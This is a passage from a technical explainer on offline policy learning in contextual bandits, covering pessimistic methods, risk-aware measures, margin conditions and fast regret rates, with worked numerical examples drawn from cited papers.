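| Fee for rare actions (2023) | A low coverage ratio | Every action has a positive propensity, and the smallest affects a term that shrinks like 1/n |
| Implicit exploration (2023) | A low smoothed ratio, with gaps allowed | None |

All three methods assume that the organisation knows its propensities. Jin and colleagues note that an analyst who has to estimate them still needs some overlap for all actions to control the estimation error.

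Gabbianelli and colleagues compared their method, implicit exploration, with the penalty for rare actions on a dataset of a million examples of letters, with 26 possible actions. When the logging policy favoured good actions, implicit exploration worked well over a wide range of constants, and clipping the propensities at a floor gave almost the same results. The penalty was much harder to tune because some propensities were as low as 10^−100, so even a β of 10^−20 made it enormous.

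### What pessimism can miss

A pessimistic learner may reject a good policy whose actions rarely appear in the log. Suppose a log of 10,000 records contains an established action with a propensity of 0.95 and an average reward of 0.5, and a new action with a propensity of 0.05 and an average reward of 0.6. With γ at 0.033, their estimates average 0.48 and 0.36, so the learner keeps the established action and loses an average reward of 0.1 per person. The log contains about 500 records of the new action, enough for plain weighting to rank the two actions correctly more than 99% of the time if each reward is 0 or 1. If γ shrinks as the theorem recommends for 1,000 policies, the new action's average estimate becomes the higher one only at about 93,000 records.

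The same weakness appeared in the letters experiment. When Gabbianelli and colleagues reversed the logging policy's preferences so that it favoured bad actions, implicit exploration did worse as γ rose, because a larger γ kept the learned policy closer to the logging policy.

They also acknowledge a 2021 result by Chenjun Xiao and colleagues for problems with no contexts, where the learner only has to pick one action. In these problems, pessimistic methods, plain maximisation and even methods that favour uncertain actions can all achieve the best possible worst-case rate. This is consistent with the lower bound of Jin and colleagues, which covers only problems where the log contains enough of the best policy's actions. Pessimism is the better choice when the log meets that condition, but an organisation with a poor log may have good reason to think that it does not.

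### Pessimism about outcomes other than the average

So far a policy's value has been its average reward, but an organisation may also care about how rewards vary. Suppose one treatment gives every patient a reward of 0.6, while another gives 0.9 to 80% of patients and 0 to the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.72, but the worst-off fifth of its patients get nothing.

Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, extend pessimism to concerns about risk. For each policy, they estimate the whole distribution of rewards, meaning, for every t, the share of people whose reward would be at most t. Inverse propensity weighting works for these shares just as it does for averages. The organisation then computes its preferred measure from the estimated distribution, such as the average reward minus a multiple of the variance, or the average reward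 among the worst-off tenth.

The method requires that small errors in the distribution cause only small errors in the measure. If the estimated share is within R(π) of the true share at every t, the estimated measure must be within L·R(π) of its true value, for some constant L. The learner picks the policy with the highest estimated measure minus L·R(π). By the three-step argument for pessimism, its regret is at most 2L·R(π*). If the best policy's propensities stay above a floor, this bound shrinks at the rate 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. A lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible for many measures, including the mean.

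Wan and colleagues conclude that these measures carry no additional statistical cost compared with the average. That is true of the rate, but the constant can be much larger. With rewards between 0 and 1, L is 1 for the average and 10 for the average among the worst-off tenth, so the second measure needs about 100 times as many records for the same numerical guarantee. (Their formula for this kind of measure averages the highest outcomes. A cautious organisation would use the lowest rewards instead, which leaves L unchanged.)

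The numerical guarantee is weak even for the average. With linear rules in two variables, two actions with propensities of one half, and 10,000 records, the limit on regret from the simplest estimate at 95 per cent confidence is 1.39, which is more than the whole range of rewards.

Wan and colleagues argue that their approach is preferable even for average rewards when the log has gaps. The method of Jin and colleagues in effect gives an infinite penalty to any policy that takes an action in a context where it was never logged. Wan and colleagues instead assign the lowest possible reward to the people for whom the policy does this, and add their share of the population to R(π). If the best policy takes never-logged actions for 2% of people, this adds 0.04 to the limit on regret for the average reward, as implicit exploration does. A model of rewards can fill these gaps instead, and its error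 there then replaces the share.

### Why few borderline cases make learning faster

All of these bounds shrink like 1/√n at best. Kitagawa and Tetenov showed that no method has a faster worst-case rate by constructing a population in which the effect of treatment is always slightly too small to detect with a log of the given length. Real populations may contain few such borderline cases, so they also studied populations that satisfy a margin condition, which limits the share of people for whom the two actions are nearly tied. In their version, the share of people whose effect is between −t and t must be at most (t/η)^α, for every t up to some positive constant η. A larger α means fewer borderline cases.

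They also assume realizability, meaning that the class contains the first-best policy. The expected regret against that policy is then at most a constant times (d/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)), where d is the VC dimension, and no method has a faster worst-case rate under these assumptions. The table shows what this means in practice.

| How effects behave near zero | α | Regret bound shrinks like | Extra data needed to cut the bound tenfold |
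|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| Effect equals −x³, with x uniform between −½ and ½ | 1/3 | n^(−4/7) | 56 times |
| Effects have a bounded density | 1 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times |
| No effects within some distance of zero | As large as desired | Close to n^(−1) | Close to 10 times |

The last row shows the reason most clearly. Suppose every effect is at least h in size, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and propensities are at least τ.

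1. Each wrong decision costs at least h, so a policy with regret g against the first-best policy makes a wrong decision for at most a share g/h of people.
2. The two policies disagree only about those people. The standard error of the estimated difference between them is therefore at most √(2g/(hτn)), by the earlier bound for paired comparisons.
3. The worse policy can win by luck only if g is no more than a few standard errors, say c of them. This means that g ≤ c·√(2g/(hτn)), or g ≤ 2c²/(hτn).

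Policies with little regret make nearly the same decisions as the first-best policy, so the noise in comparing them shrinks along with the regret. If h is 0.2, the propensities are one half and c is 4 (roughly right for 1,000 policies), the limit is about 0.03 for 10,000 records and 0.003 for 100,000. At the usual rate, ten times as much data would reduce the limit only by a factor of about three.

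The margin condition fails for every positive α if training has no effect on some group, even though nobody in that group loses anything from a wrong decision.

Realizability matters because the first step breaks down when the class excludes the first-best policy. In the earlier example with three equal groups and effects of 1, −1 and 1, no effect is close to zero. But among policies with a single cut-off, treating only the first group, treating only the third group and treating everybody all gain 1/3. These policies have the same value but treat very different people, so the noise in comparing them does not shrink. If the third effect is really 1 + ε or 1 − ε, with ε about 1/√n, we cannot reliably tell from the log whether to treat only the first group, and the regret from a mistake is ε/3. The margin condition alone therefore cannot guarantee a faster rate against the best policy in a class.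 Realizability alone does not help either, because it leaves Kitagawa and Tetenov's worst-case bounds unchanged without the margin condition.

### Faster rates when the class excludes the first-best policy

In *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025) prove fast regret rates against the best policy in the class without assuming realizability. They use losses between −1 and 0, but the results below are in terms of value.

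Their replacement for the margin condition concerns weights. Suppose policy π had produced a log, and an analyst used it to evaluate π*, the best policy in the class. The weights would be π*(a|x)/π(a|x). Girard and colleagues require that, for some β between 0 and 1 (β may equal 1 but not 0), every policy π in the class satisfies

variance of the weights ≤ constant × (regret of π against π*)^β.

Under this condition, which Houssam Zenati and colleagues introduced in 2023, a policy that is nearly as good as the best one must also take nearly the same actions with nearly the same probabilities.

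The class does not have to contain the first-best policy, as an example with one context and two actions shows. The better action earns 0.5 more on average, and the class contains every policy that takes it with a probability θ between 0.1 and 0.9. The first-best policy always takes the better action, so the class excludes it, and the best permitted policy has θ = 0.9.

| θ | Regret against θ = 0.9 | Variance of the weights |
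|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.89 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Near the best permitted policy, the variance falls with the square of the regret, so the condition holds with β = 1, the most favourable case. The best permitted policy is still worse than the first-best policy by 0.05 per decision, and a faster rate does not reduce this approximation error.

The example is too simple to show that the condition is common, since its policies do not involve choosing whom to treat. The condition can fail in the three-group example. Suppose each single-cut-off policy follows its rule 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Treating the first group and treating the third still have equal values, so the regret of one against the other is zero, but the variance of the weights is positive, and no β satisfies the condition. An organisation with a restricted class would therefore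 need some reason to believe that no two dissimilar policies are nearly tied for best, which is hard to check without already knowing the best policy.

The rates apply to the total regret over T decisions. If β is 1 and a fixed number of parameters describes the class, the total grows like (ln T)², compared with √T in the usual worst case. Ignoring constants, (ln T)² and √T are about 85 and 100 for 10,000 decisions, and about 191 and 1,000 for a million, so the advantage may appear only after many decisions. If β is below 1, the average regret per decision shrinks like T^(−1/(2−β)), up to logarithmic factors. Larger classes have slower rates.

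Girard and colleagues also connect their condition to the margin condition. If the class contains the first-best policy, the margin condition holds with exponent α, and every policy gives the best action at least some fixed probability, then their condition holds with β = α/(1 + α). The rate is then T^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), with the same exponent that Kitagawa and Tetenov found.

However, the theorem also limits the size of the class, which it measures using distances between the logarithms of the policies' probabilities. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so in practice policies must give every action some probability. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover deterministic cut-offs or decision trees, and an organisation would have to add some randomness to them before applying it.

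The algorithm collects its own data, which is a more important limit for an organisation with an existing log. After each decision, it learns a new policy from all the records so far, using capped weights and a variance penalty, and uses it for the next decision. As its policies approach the best one in the class, the weights for evaluating the best policy approach 1 and their variance falls, so new records become more informative. The bias from capping the weights at M is at most their variance divided by M − 1, so it shrinks too, and the proof does not require a floor on the propensities. With a fixed log, the logging policy never gets closer to the best policy, and the theorem does not apply.

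The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the exact optimum after every decision, although the objective is generally not convex. In their main benchmark, Girard and colleagues ran an approximation that stored only the latest 200 records and updated the policy every five decisions. On 100 classification datasets turned into sequences of decisions, it did significantly better than a simple greedy method on 43 and significantly worse on 33. Compared with three more sophisticated methods, it did significantly better on 30, 25 and 57 datasets and significantly worse on 34, 20 and 4, respectively. A controlled simulation supported the theory more directly, since regret grew more slowly for larger β, at roughly the predicted rates.

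Girard and colleagues also tested their penalised objective on fixed logs. In one simulation, every method learned worse policies as the logging policy became less random and overlap weakened, but theirs outperformed plain weighting, reward prediction and doubly robust learning throughout. In other simulations, it did especially well when overlap was weak or the reward model was misspecified. These results favour a variance penalty for logs with poor coverage, but they compare methods trained on the same log, so they are not evidence that regret on a fixed log shrinks at the faster rate.
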